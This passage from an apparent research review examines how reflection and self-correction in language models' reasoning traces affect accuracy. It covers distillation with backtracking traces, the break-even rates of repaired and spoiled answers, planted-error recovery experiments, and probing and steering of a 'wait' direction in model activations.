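| Accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, % | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Countdown | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Sudoku | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |

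Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the training examples. Two smaller models, one Qwen and one Llama, also did best with no backtracks on Arc 1D and one backtrack on Countdown. The Sudoku result is less reliable. The smaller Qwen model scored 14.4% with no backtracks, 0% with one, 28.9% with five and 0% with ten, which looks more like training sometimes failing than a smooth effect of backtracking.

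Output length explains at most part of the Countdown result. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose from 38.9% with no backtracks to 69.7% with one, while its average output grew from 109 tokens to 796. With three backtracks, average output was similar, at 745 tokens, but accuracy fell to 32.4%.

Cai and colleagues ran one small test on ordinary mathematics. A larger model rewrote worked solutions from the MATH benchmark so that each contained an error and a recovery from it. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 20.8% when trained on the original solutions and 25.7% when trained on the rewritten ones. The larger model may also have explained the steps better when it rewrote them, so the errors may account for little of the gain.

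The benefit of backtracking examples may also depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compares models trained on Countdown searches with models trained on direct solutions. After supervised training alone, backtracking was not always the better use of extra computation, and further training with GRPO produced qualitatively different results.

### Priming a model before reinforcement learning

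Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tried to explain why some models gain much more from reinforcement learning than others. They trained two base models, each with 3 billion weights, on Countdown in the same way. Qwen2.5 reached about 60% accuracy and Llama 3.2 about 30%. Even before this training, Qwen verified its results and backtracked much more often than Llama.

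To see whether these habits caused the gap, they first fine-tuned the models on 1,000 Countdown traces written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a step they call priming. They instructed Claude to use only certain behaviours in each set of traces. One set had only backtracking, others combined it with verification, subgoals or working backwards from the target, and one had all four.

After priming on traces with backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. Priming on traces with all four behaviours but only wrong answers worked as well as priming on the normal set. Priming on empty traces, or on placeholder text as long as the real traces, left Llama at around 30% to 35%.

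Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours are a cause of the improvement. The placeholder text rules out length alone as the explanation, but it contains no arithmetic. Llama may have learned from Claude's traces how to work through combinations of numbers, which it could also learn from traces with wrong answers. Ordinary working of the same length but without backtracking would be a better control, though it is hard to write for Countdown, where solving a puzzle mostly means trying combinations and dropping the ones that miss the target. Every set of real traces also included backtracking, so the experiment can't show what effect verification has without backtracking.

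Their experiment with more varied text is more convincing, because general mathematical text is unlikely to have taught Llama how to play Countdown. They selected mathematical web pages that showed the four behaviours and others that showed almost none, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups in the same question, thought and answer format. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the version trained on text with the behaviours matched Qwen, while the other improved only a little. However, the rewriting model was told to include the behaviours in only one group, so the two texts may differ in other ways, such as how fully they explain each step.

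### Wrong answers, missing keywords and shuffled steps

Wrong answers in longer traces also did little harm. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* compares versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on 4,618 traces from another reasoning model, with the traces damaged in a different way for each version.

| Training traces | Average on four mathematics benchmarks, % |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2 |
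| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

Training on the unaltered traces raised the average by 12.1 points, and training on traces with wrong answers lost 3.2 points of that gain, or about a quarter. But the comparison is too noisy for a difference of that size to be reliable. Half of the average comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 70 problems between them, and the model scored higher with half of the keywords removed (65.9%) than with a fifth removed (62.3%).

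The damage from shuffling is harder to attribute to chance. Shuffling removed about 10 of the 12 points gained, even though the model still wrote long responses and used more reasoning keywords than the one trained on unaltered traces. More than 92% of its responses opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Learning to sound reflective is clearly not enough, but the experiment does not show that the model needs reflection in particular, because shuffling also puts the ordinary steps of a solution in the wrong order. Deleting the steps has another problem, because it made the model's responses much shorter.

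Kopiczko and colleagues also found that training on traces with wrong answers did no harm. They trained Olmo3-7B for 16 passes on 400 of Qwen3-8B's traces. The model scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA when the traces ended in wrong answers, compared with 37.3% and 23.4% when they ended in correct ones. They suggest that the wrong answers came from harder problems, from which a model may learn more. These results don't show that a model can learn from nonsense, since a long failed attempt can contain many good steps, and accuracy fell to almost nothing when every digit was random.

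### Direct and reasoned answers from the same teacher

*Scale or Reason?* covers a much wider range of tasks. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, answered every training question both with its reasoning mode on and with it off. The team then trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on either the reasoned answers or the direct ones, using 1.3 million general questions or 300,000 mathematics questions. The table shows how many points higher the models trained on reasoned answers scored than those trained on direct answers.

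| Training questions | Test | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | General, open-ended | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| General | General, multiple-choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| General | Mathematics, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
| General | Mathematics, multiple-choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |
| Mathematics | General, open-ended | −23.6 | −12.5 | −11.2 | −6.1 | −1.6 |
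| Mathematics | General, multiple-choice | −14.9 | −8.1 | −0.5 | +6.6 | +8.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, open-ended | −5.3 | +3.2 | +12.0 | +14.0 | +14.9 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, multiple-choice | −8.2 | +2.2 | +7.0 | +8.4 | +7.6 |

Reasoned answers helped in 28 of the 40 comparisons. The gains were largest in mathematics. Most of the losses were in small models, especially those trained only on mathematics and tested on something else. The main findings were the same with a second teacher model, from Nvidia, and with student models from Google's Gemma family.

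The reasoned answers were also 5 to 20 times as long. For the same amount of training computation, a larger model trained on direct answers was usually the better choice. On general multiple-choice questions, for instance, a 7-billion-weight model trained on direct answers did about as well as a 3-billion-weight model trained on reasoned ones, with a fifth of the training computation. Reasoned answers justified the extra computation only on open-ended tasks, with models of 7 billion weights or more.

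When the team trained student models on a shuffled mix of direct and reasoned answers, with 25% to 50% of them reasoned, the students kept their answers short but still did substantially better in mathematics than students trained only on direct answers. This fits Kang and colleagues' results. Some of what a model learns from long traces evidently helps it even when it doesn't write one.

Using one teacher for both kinds of answer removes a major source of doubt in ordinary distillation studies, and the results are good evidence that reasoned examples cause the gains. They don't isolate the effect of reflection, because reasoned answers also contain planning and many more intermediate steps. The final answers in the reasoned examples may also be more accurate, since the teacher probably makes fewer mistakes with its reasoning mode on.

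### Small students, mostly in mathematics

The student models in these experiments are all open and have at most 32 billion weights, and most have 14 billion or fewer. *Scale or Reason?* includes tests of reading, common sense, law, physics and code, but the experiments that vary reflection itself use only mathematics and puzzles. A program can check the answers to these problems, and a model can often test a candidate answer by putting it back into the problem. A model might learn less from reflection, or learn something different, in areas where checking is harder.

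Results for one student model may not hold for another, even within mathematics. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that traces from 235-billion- and 671-billion-parameter teachers often improved students less than traces from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, and that DeepSeek-R1's traces often did little to improve a 3-billion-parameter student. Kang and colleagues' comparison of cut traces used two students and two teachers. The best amount of reflection for a much larger model could be quite different, especially if long reinforcement learning follows.

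## When reflection corrects errors and when it does not

Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of reflections only confirm the answer a model already has. The rest can correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong, so the benefit depends on how often each happens and on how many answers were wrong before reflection.

### The break-even point

Suppose that reflection repairs 20% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. For every 1,000 questions:

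| Accuracy before reflection | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Accuracy after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 25 | 57.5% |
| 80% | 40 | 40 | 80.0% |
| 90% | 20 | 45 | 87.5% |

If reflection corrects a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones, it leaves accuracy unchanged when the accuracy of the first answers is r / (r + s). Here that is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. A model whose first answers improve past this point will lose accuracy by reflecting, even if r and s stay the same.

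In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, SCoRe training raised the break-even point for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH from about 24%, well below the model's first-attempt accuracy, to about 86%, mainly because the share of right answers that the model spoiled fell from 30% to 2.3%. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained with some methods corrected themselves often on MATH and GSM8K but had lower final accuracy than models that corrected themselves less.

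*Correction and Corruption* (2026) analyses self-revision through the same two rates and cites work by Liu and Meng that extends them to repeated rounds. If the rates in the example stayed constant, each round would close a quarter of the gap between accuracy and 80%, whether accuracy started above or below that level. Real models seem to level off sooner. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy rarely kept rising after the first one or two rounds, and a model might fix one mistake and then make a new one two rounds later.

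*When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (Li, Yang and Ettinger, 2024) found that prompting GPT-3.5 to reflect, without training it to do so, made its answers worse on HotpotQA but better on TruthfulQA. The model answered each question four times independently, criticised each answer, and then wrote a final answer with all the answers and critiques in view. It was not told which answers were right. On HotpotQA, a single ordinary answer was right 80.3% of the time. Accuracy was 80.8% when the model saw its four answers without the critiques and 76.2% when it saw both, so the critiques lowered accuracy. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, reflection raised an automatic quality score from 66.8 to 72.8.

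Li and colleagues then looked at HotpotQA questions by difficulty, adding wrong answers to get a wider range of cases. Reflection helped when few of the ten candidate answers were right and hurt when many were. It began to hurt when about 20% of the candidates were right for easy questions, 30% for medium ones and 50% for hard ones. Some of this is unavoidable, since changing the answer can't hurt when every candidate is wrong or help when every candidate is right. That doesn't explain why the threshold was higher for harder questions. Users normally don't know how many candidates are right, so they suggest reflecting when the candidates disagree.

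### Behaviours that go with right answers

Reasoning models choose for themselves when to reflect, which makes the effect harder to measure. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight of the models handle only text and seven also handle images. About half are reasoning models, and most of the others are instruction-tuned models from the same families. GPT-4o read each trace and marked which behaviours it contained. For each behaviour b, they calculated its Behavioural Lift:

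Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Self-correction appeared in 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' traces, depending on the benchmark, and in 3% to 15% of the comparison models'. The table gives the frequencies on MATH-500 and the Lift over all three text benchmarks.

| Behaviour | Reasoning models, % of traces | Comparison models, % of traces | Lift, points |
|---|---|---|---|
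| Self-correction | 54.6 | 12.5 | +12.4 |
| Testing alternatives | 42.8 | 12.8 | +1.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 43.5 | 8.1 | −13.9 |
| Confidence that fits the reasoning | 66.1 | 67.9 | +79.6 |
| Using the right facts and methods | 78.9 | 74.4 | +80.3 |

Text traces with a self-correction were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 58.9% for those without one. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that reasoning training does not favour the behaviours most closely associated with right answers, though they note that Lift does not establish causation.

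A model has to make a mistake before it can correct one, so self-corrections are concentrated in hard questions and in traces that have already gone wrong. This can hide a real benefit, as in this invented example:

| | Right, with self-correction | Right, without self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 traces on easy questions | 10 of 10 (100%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| 100 traces on hard questions | 30 of 60 (50%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
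| All 200 traces | 40 of 70 (57%) | 93 of 130 (72%) |

Self-correction goes with better results on both easy and hard questions, but its overall Lift is −14 points.

When models are compared, a high correction rate can also reflect simple mistakes in a model's first answers, because a model that makes more errors has more to correct, and its errors may be easier to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) classifies 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation slips, compared with 22% of the errors of a stronger DeepSeek model. Over three rounds of reflection, the correction rate reached 68% for GPT-3.5 but only 20% for DeepSeek.

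To hold difficulty fixed, Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, answer each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times. On 132 of the problems, some traces contained a self-correction and others did not. Traces with a self-correction were right 26.7 percentage points more often on average. For the instruction-tuned version of the model, the difference was 7.8 points. Expressing uncertainty made almost no difference in the reasoning model (+0.6 points), so the negative Lift for uncertainty in the pooled data was probably due to it being more common on harder questions.

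The 26.7 points still do not measure the effect of self-correction, because when the model understands a problem well, it is more likely both to catch a slip and to reach the right answer. Traces without any self-correction may also be unusual in other ways, since a Qwen3 model of the same size corrected itself in 82.6% of its MATH-500 traces in another part of the study.

The labels also have a weakness, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while it marked each trace. It judged that the model's confidence fitted its reasoning in 84.7% of the text traces with right answers and 0.6% of those with wrong answers. But a model that hesitates over weak reasoning and then answers wrongly has shown fitting confidence, and this should happen fairly often. The near-zero rate suggests that GPT-4o was largely marking whether the answer was right. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that GPT-4o rarely judged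 confidence to be fitting when the answer was a lucky guess, but GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses.

The self-correction label is less vulnerable to bias, because phrases like "that's not correct" are visible in the trace whatever the final answer is. But a judge given the correct answer may be more likely to label a change as a correction if it leads to that answer. Having GPT-4o label the traces again without the correct answers could test this.

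Nyandwi and colleagues also measured how often models reach the right answer despite a failure in the trace. On MATH-500, the rate was 40.8% for reasoning models and 17.8% for comparison models. Across all benchmarks, traces with a failure were 39 percentage points more likely to end correctly if they contained a self-correction. But the researchers count lucky guesses as failures, and lucky guesses are right by definition. The published rates imply that they make up about two thirds of the reasoning models' recoveries on MATH-500. Without them, the reasoning models would probably still have the higher rate, but real recoveries must be much rarer than 40.8%.

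A small prompting experiment tested the effect of doubt more directly. When prompted to express doubt at every step, Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. Constant doubt didn't help, though the prompt may have changed more than the amount of doubt.

### Planted errors

Experimenters who plant errors themselves don't need a judge to find them. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, introduced an error, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division. The original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it, with no hint that anything was wrong. In a second version, every model continued from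 the same altered openings, written by a different model.

| Accuracy, % | GSM8K, no error | Error in own opening | Error in another model's opening | MATH-500, no error | Error in own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 50.8 |
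| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 recovered from nearly all the errors, while the smallest models recovered from very few. Llama and Qwen2.5 recovered fairly often even though neither is a reasoning model. In one solution, Llama continued from an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, then corrected the rate to the 1.2 given in the problem and recalculated. Silver and colleagues take these recoveries as evidence that reasoning training amplifies an ability that models already have.

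DeepSeek-R1 is about nine times the size of the next largest model, so the table does not show how much of its lead comes from training. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, would have been a better comparison, but the services that Silver and colleagues used could not make it continue from a prepared opening. QwQ is better evidence that training matters, because on GSM8K it recovered from errors in its own openings more often than models twice its size. But it lost this advantage when the opening came from another model, apparently because the unfamiliar style did not trigger its usual self-checking. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) also reports that a change of style can impair recovery even when it introduces no error.

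Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, since the model would be unlikely to write them itself and some contradict a number in the question. A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model corrected its written reasoning. According to *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models often answer correctly even when a planted error has corrupted their reasoning trace.

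### Recovering from a distraction

Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 open reasoning models with a larger disturbance. On questions that a model could already solve, they cut off its reasoning trace at one of five points, from the start to 80% of the way through. They then inserted the first fifth of the same model's trace for a different question and let the model continue. To answer correctly, the model had to drop the inserted reasoning and return to the original question.

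On questions that all 15 models normally solved every time, they recovered 74.9% of the time on average in mathematics and 59.1% in programming. Benchmark scores did not predict which models would do well:

| Model | Average on five mathematics benchmarks, % | Recovery in mathematics, % |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 |
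| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 72.3 | 69.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.2, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

The test mostly measures whether a model can keep track of the question. Distractions did the most harm at the start of the trace, before the model had restated the problem. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original trace, average recovery rose above 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B. A model could also be good at noticing that a passage about carbon dating is irrelevant to an equation but bad at finding a wrong step in a relevant argument, or the reverse.

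They also trained small Qwen2.5 models on correct traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The students reached similar benchmark scores, but those taught by AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often, like their teacher. A developer who selects traces only for correct answers would not notice this weakness.

Li and Goyal then trained two of the weaker students further with GRPO. Recovery rose by 15 to 29 points, while benchmark scores rose by only 5 to 8, and the students caught up with those taught by the other models. Li and Goyal suggest that reinforcement learning helps because the model encounters its own failures in training, whereas the SFT examples were all successful. This fits Kumar and colleagues' experience with SCoRe. But reinforcement learning does not guarantee good recovery, since AM-Thinking-32B had also gone through it.

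### A theory of when reflection helps

A model that detects its mistakes may still gain little if it detects them too late. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) analyses this mathematically, comparing a model that makes independent attempts at a problem with one that makes them in sequence, keeping its earlier failures and reflections in context.

A solution can be modelled as a path through a tree, with up to n steps and at most W options at each step. With three options at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible paths. Learning that an attempt's first step was wrong rules out 19,683 of them, whereas learning only that the complete attempt failed rules out one. If each step had a 50% chance of being right, independent attempts would succeed about once in 1,024 tries, and each extra step would halve the chance.

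The theory makes four main assumptions:

- From any correct partial solution, the model has at least a small chance γ of choosing a correct next step.
- Once the model has made the same first mistake m times, its reflection on a further failure identifies that mistake with probability at least p. Otherwise the reflection picks a later wrong step.
- Each time a reflection marks a step as wrong, the model becomes less likely to choose it again. The parameter η sets the size of this change.
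- The model never resumes from a point beyond a step it has marked as wrong.

Under these conditions, the model finds a correct solution with probability at least 1 − δ within T attempts, where

T = Õ( nWm + (nW / pη) log(1/γ) + (1/p²) log(1/δ) )

The symbol Õ omits constants and some logarithmic factors. If the other quantities stay fixed, the number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to the length of the solution, whereas with independent attempts it can grow exponentially. Correct steps to which the model assigns very low probability are also less of an obstacle. Reducing γ from one in ten to one in a million makes the middle term only six times larger.

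The advantage of reflection depends on finding the first mistake. Wolf and colleagues prove that if reflection finds errors only in the second half of a solution with n steps, the chance of choosing a correct first step may not improve for 2^(n/2) attempts, or 1,024 attempts for a 20-step solution. In this theory, the confirmatory reflections that dominate real traces do nothing to narrow the search, and they can lower the chance of success by endorsing a wrong step and making it more likely.

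It is uncertain how often real models find the first mistake. Wolf and colleagues planted single errors in chains of arithmetic and simple equations and asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to point to the earliest wrong step. It often picked the right step, and sometimes a later one. These tasks are much simpler than competition problems, and the prompt told the model to look for an error. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that early errors in failed traces from a trial run of GRPO usually carried through to the end, though this is partly because the researchers left out traces with correct answers. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* proposes that mistakes in setting up a problem are harder to correct than slips in calculation. A model sets up a problem before it calculates, so the earliest mistakes, which would be the most useful to find, may also be the hardest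 to correct.

Wolf and colleagues also checked the theory on AIME 2025 using two of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, which have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They cut traces at intervals of about 1,000 tokens and had the model continue from each cut to estimate its chance of reaching the right answer. In successful traces, this chance generally rose in several steps, with occasional falls. In failed traces, it stayed low and fluctuated. Most self-corrections in the smaller model's successful traces changed the chance only slightly, some reduced it, and a few increased it a lot.

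This is consistent with the theory but tests it only weakly. A trace that ends in the right answer will almost always show a rising chance of success, because the later cuts include most of the solution. The check also does not compare sequential attempts with the same number of independent ones, which is the subject of the theory's main prediction. Wolf and colleagues also found that reasoning models sometimes return to steps they have already rejected, which contradicts the fourth assumption and accounts for many of the models' failures.

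## Finding and steering reflection inside the model

A model's text shows when it reflects, but not what inside the model causes this. With an open model, researchers can look for a pattern in the activations just before the word "wait", in both the base model and the trained one. They can then strengthen or weaken that pattern to see whether the model reflects more or less.

### Probes and steering vectors

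Most of this work uses the difference of means. Researchers collect activations from positions just before reflections and from other positions, average each group, and subtract:

v = mean activation before reflection − mean activation elsewhere

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the method works the same way with two:

| | Activations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Before reflection | (3, 1), (5, 2), (4, 3) | (4, 2) |
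| Elsewhere | (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

Here v = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1).

This vector can serve as a probe. Multiplying an activation by v, number by number, and adding the results gives a score. The three activations before reflection score 10, 17 and 15, and the other three score 3, 7 and 2, so a cut-off of 9 separates the groups. A new activation of (1, 2) scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, which suggests no reflection is coming. Many probes instead use logistic regression, which finds the direction that best predicts the label and turns the score into a probability.

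The same vector can steer the model. While the model writes, the experimenter replaces the activation h at some layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, the activation (1, 2) becomes (4, 3) and scores 15. If the model then reflects more, and reflects less when α is negative, the direction affects reflection.

A probe alone cannot show how a model works, because it can succeed for unrelated reasons. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes to tell which of three kinds of reasoning Qwen3-14B was doing. The probes were 100% accurate, but fell to chance once the researchers removed differences in the source of the questions, the number of answer options and the length of the responses. A model may also contain information that it fails to use. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026),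 a probe of the last layer found the right answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model gave a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance.

Steering helps with both problems, since a direction that the later layers don't use would have no effect on the text. But strong steering can produce activations unlike any the later layers received in training, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out.

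### Reflection in a base model

Zhu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model of the same size on MATH-500. They counted an answer as reflective if it contained any of 17 expressions such as "wait", "recheck" or "think again". The base model reflected in 0.6% of its answers and the distilled model in nearly all of its own. When they cut the distilled model's traces just before the reflection and had the base model continue them, the base model reflected 18.6% of the time.

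Zhu and colleagues conclude that the ability to reflect emerges in pretraining but rarely shows. A simpler explanation is that a base model continues text in the same style, and these texts came from a model that writes "wait" very often. Cutting the same traces at points where no reflection followed would help to decide between the two. If the base model wrote "wait" just as often there, it would only be matching the style. The count also doesn't show whether the base model's reflections found any errors. In the published example of spontaneous reflection, "Reconsider" opens a numbered heading in a solution, and the step could have been part of the plan.

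Zhu and colleagues built their vector by comparing activations at the last token before "wait" with activations at the same token, often a full stop, where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. Matching the token prevents the vector from merely encoding punctuation. In two-dimensional plots, the two groups of activations formed separate clusters in both models, and the separation grew clearer in later layers. The base model's clusters are not very surprising, because a model that predicts "wait" more often in some places than in others must have different activations there.

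They steered with a variant of the formula above. It multiplies αv by the activation's score before adding it, which amplifies whatever is already present of the pattern.

| | MATH-500, % | With steering | AIME 2024, % | With steering | Tokens on MATH-500 | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 84.1 | 87.4 | 29.2 | 33.5 | 4,755 | 9,458 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 92.7 | 93.5 | 55.8 | 58.2 | 3,585 | 8,959 |
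| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.5 | 36.9 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 1,515 | 1,836 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 56.8 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 1,294 | 2,671 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.0 | 57.7 | 3.5 | 16.5 | 1,613 | 2,887 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 12%, which matches Qwen2.5-7B's gain of 12.0 percentage points on MATH-500. The large gains are all in models without reasoning training, and their starting scores look too low. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the base Qwen2.5-7B without steering, well above the 56.8% reported here with steering. The vector may have partly made up for a poor prompt or output format. GPQA Diamond has a similar problem, since steering raised the smaller distilled model from 14.0% to 18.9%, which is still below random guessing.

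The gains in the distilled models are smaller, and on MATH-500 they require about twice as many tokens or more. Zhu and colleagues also chose α using a tenth of each benchmark, which is three problems for AIME. Still, steering the 1.5-billion-weight model worked slightly better than appending "wait" to its answers to make it continue, which scored 85.5% on MATH-500 with answers of similar length. So the vector probably does more than insert a word. Steering in the opposite direction shortened the 7-billion-weight model's answers by about a third and lowered its accuracy by only 1.5 points.

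### What the word "wait" can show

"Wait" accounted for 97.2% of the reflections that Zhu and colleagues detected in the distilled model's answers, so their comparison of the two models largely measures how often each writes that word.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced where models get the habit of writing "wait", a common opening for a reflection. They examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning directly from base models that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the 18 still wrote "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, improved from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens. No other common opening for a reflection took its place. But when 14 models that started from base models without the word were fine-tuned on reasoning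 traces, 13 picked it up.

Distillation would therefore be expected to produce the jump from 0.6% to nearly 100% in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, whether or not the model also became better at finding errors. When "wait" becomes more frequent during reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the base model may already have been using it.

The word is not meaningless, though. Kou and colleagues gave the 7-billion-weight OLMo-3 pairs of partial solutions that were identical except for one planted arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences:

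| "Wait" appeared, % | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1 | 19.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7 | 25.4 |

The base model already responded to errors, and reinforcement learning strengthened this response more than it increased false alarms. This is better evidence of an existing ability than a count of keywords. However, the model almost never wrote "wait" until a late stage of pretraining, when its developers added reasoning traces to the data. So although its developers call it a base model, it had already received some training on reflection.

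### A direction that works only after training

Ward and colleagues tested whether the base model and the trained model respond differently to the same pattern. DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B wrote traces for 300 questions, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the distilled model backtracked. The researchers ran these traces through both the base model and the distilled model and computed one vector from each model's activations at layer 10 of 32. They took the activations from 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking sentence, usually near the start of the previous sentence. Vectors from these positions induced more backtracking than vectors from the backtracking sentence itself.

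Both vectors made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, and the vector from the base model worked about as well as the other. Neither had this effect on the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant to backtracking and that fine-tuning taught the model to act on it.

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. This measure is

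cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

where v · w is the same sum of products as the probe score and |v| is the length of v. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Random directions in a space as large as this model's activations, with 4,096 numbers each, would usually score within 0.03 of zero. But the distilled model began as a copy of the base model, and both vectors come from the same text, so a high similarity is to be expected. The models' different responses to the vectors are more informative.

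Several controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance would have had the same effect. Ward and colleagues tried adding random noise, adding the average activation, enlarging the existing activation, and steering with vectors for two other behaviours, deduction and setting up the problem. All had much less effect, although noise made the distilled model write "wait" somewhat more often. They also found that the base model's vector does not directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but" when converted into token probabilities, so some later layer has to turn the pattern into the word.

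The result for the base model is less certain because the test counted only "wait" and "hmm". A base model that seldom uses these words could respond to the vector by questioning its work in other words, which the count would miss. The count also becomes less reliable under steering. GPT-4o labelled 63% of sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, but only 48% with strong steering. The researchers themselves judged about 83% of such sentences to be backtracking, and they think GPT-4o sometimes gave backtracking another label, such as estimating uncertainty.

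Ward and colleagues studied one model and describe their finding as an existence proof. The direction is active in many places where the model does not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. They suspect the direction is one of several signals that act together. They also investigated whether it represents something like uncertainty, but found no clear answer.

### Reconsidering or just continuing

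A direction that separates reflection from other text could represent doubt, or something that usually comes with reflection, such as continuing to work instead of answering. In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) gave two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, grade-school maths problems with faulty solutions. They added a word or symbol to the end of each solution. Words like "wait" were meant to trigger reflection, symbols like "#" to leave the choice to the model, and words like "answer" to prevent reflection.

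| Average accuracy, % | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait", "Alternatively", "Check" | 39.7 | 58.6 |
| "#", "%", end-of-text marker | 29.5 | 33.5 |
| "Answer", "Result", "Output" | 5.1 | 14.7 |

Chang and colleagues computed steering vectors between these levels, and the vectors changed accuracy in the intended direction. Steering towards reflection helped less than adding "wait" to the text, and it had a smaller effect than steering away from reflection. They suggest that suppression only has to stop the model, whereas reflection requires it to go back over its reasoning.

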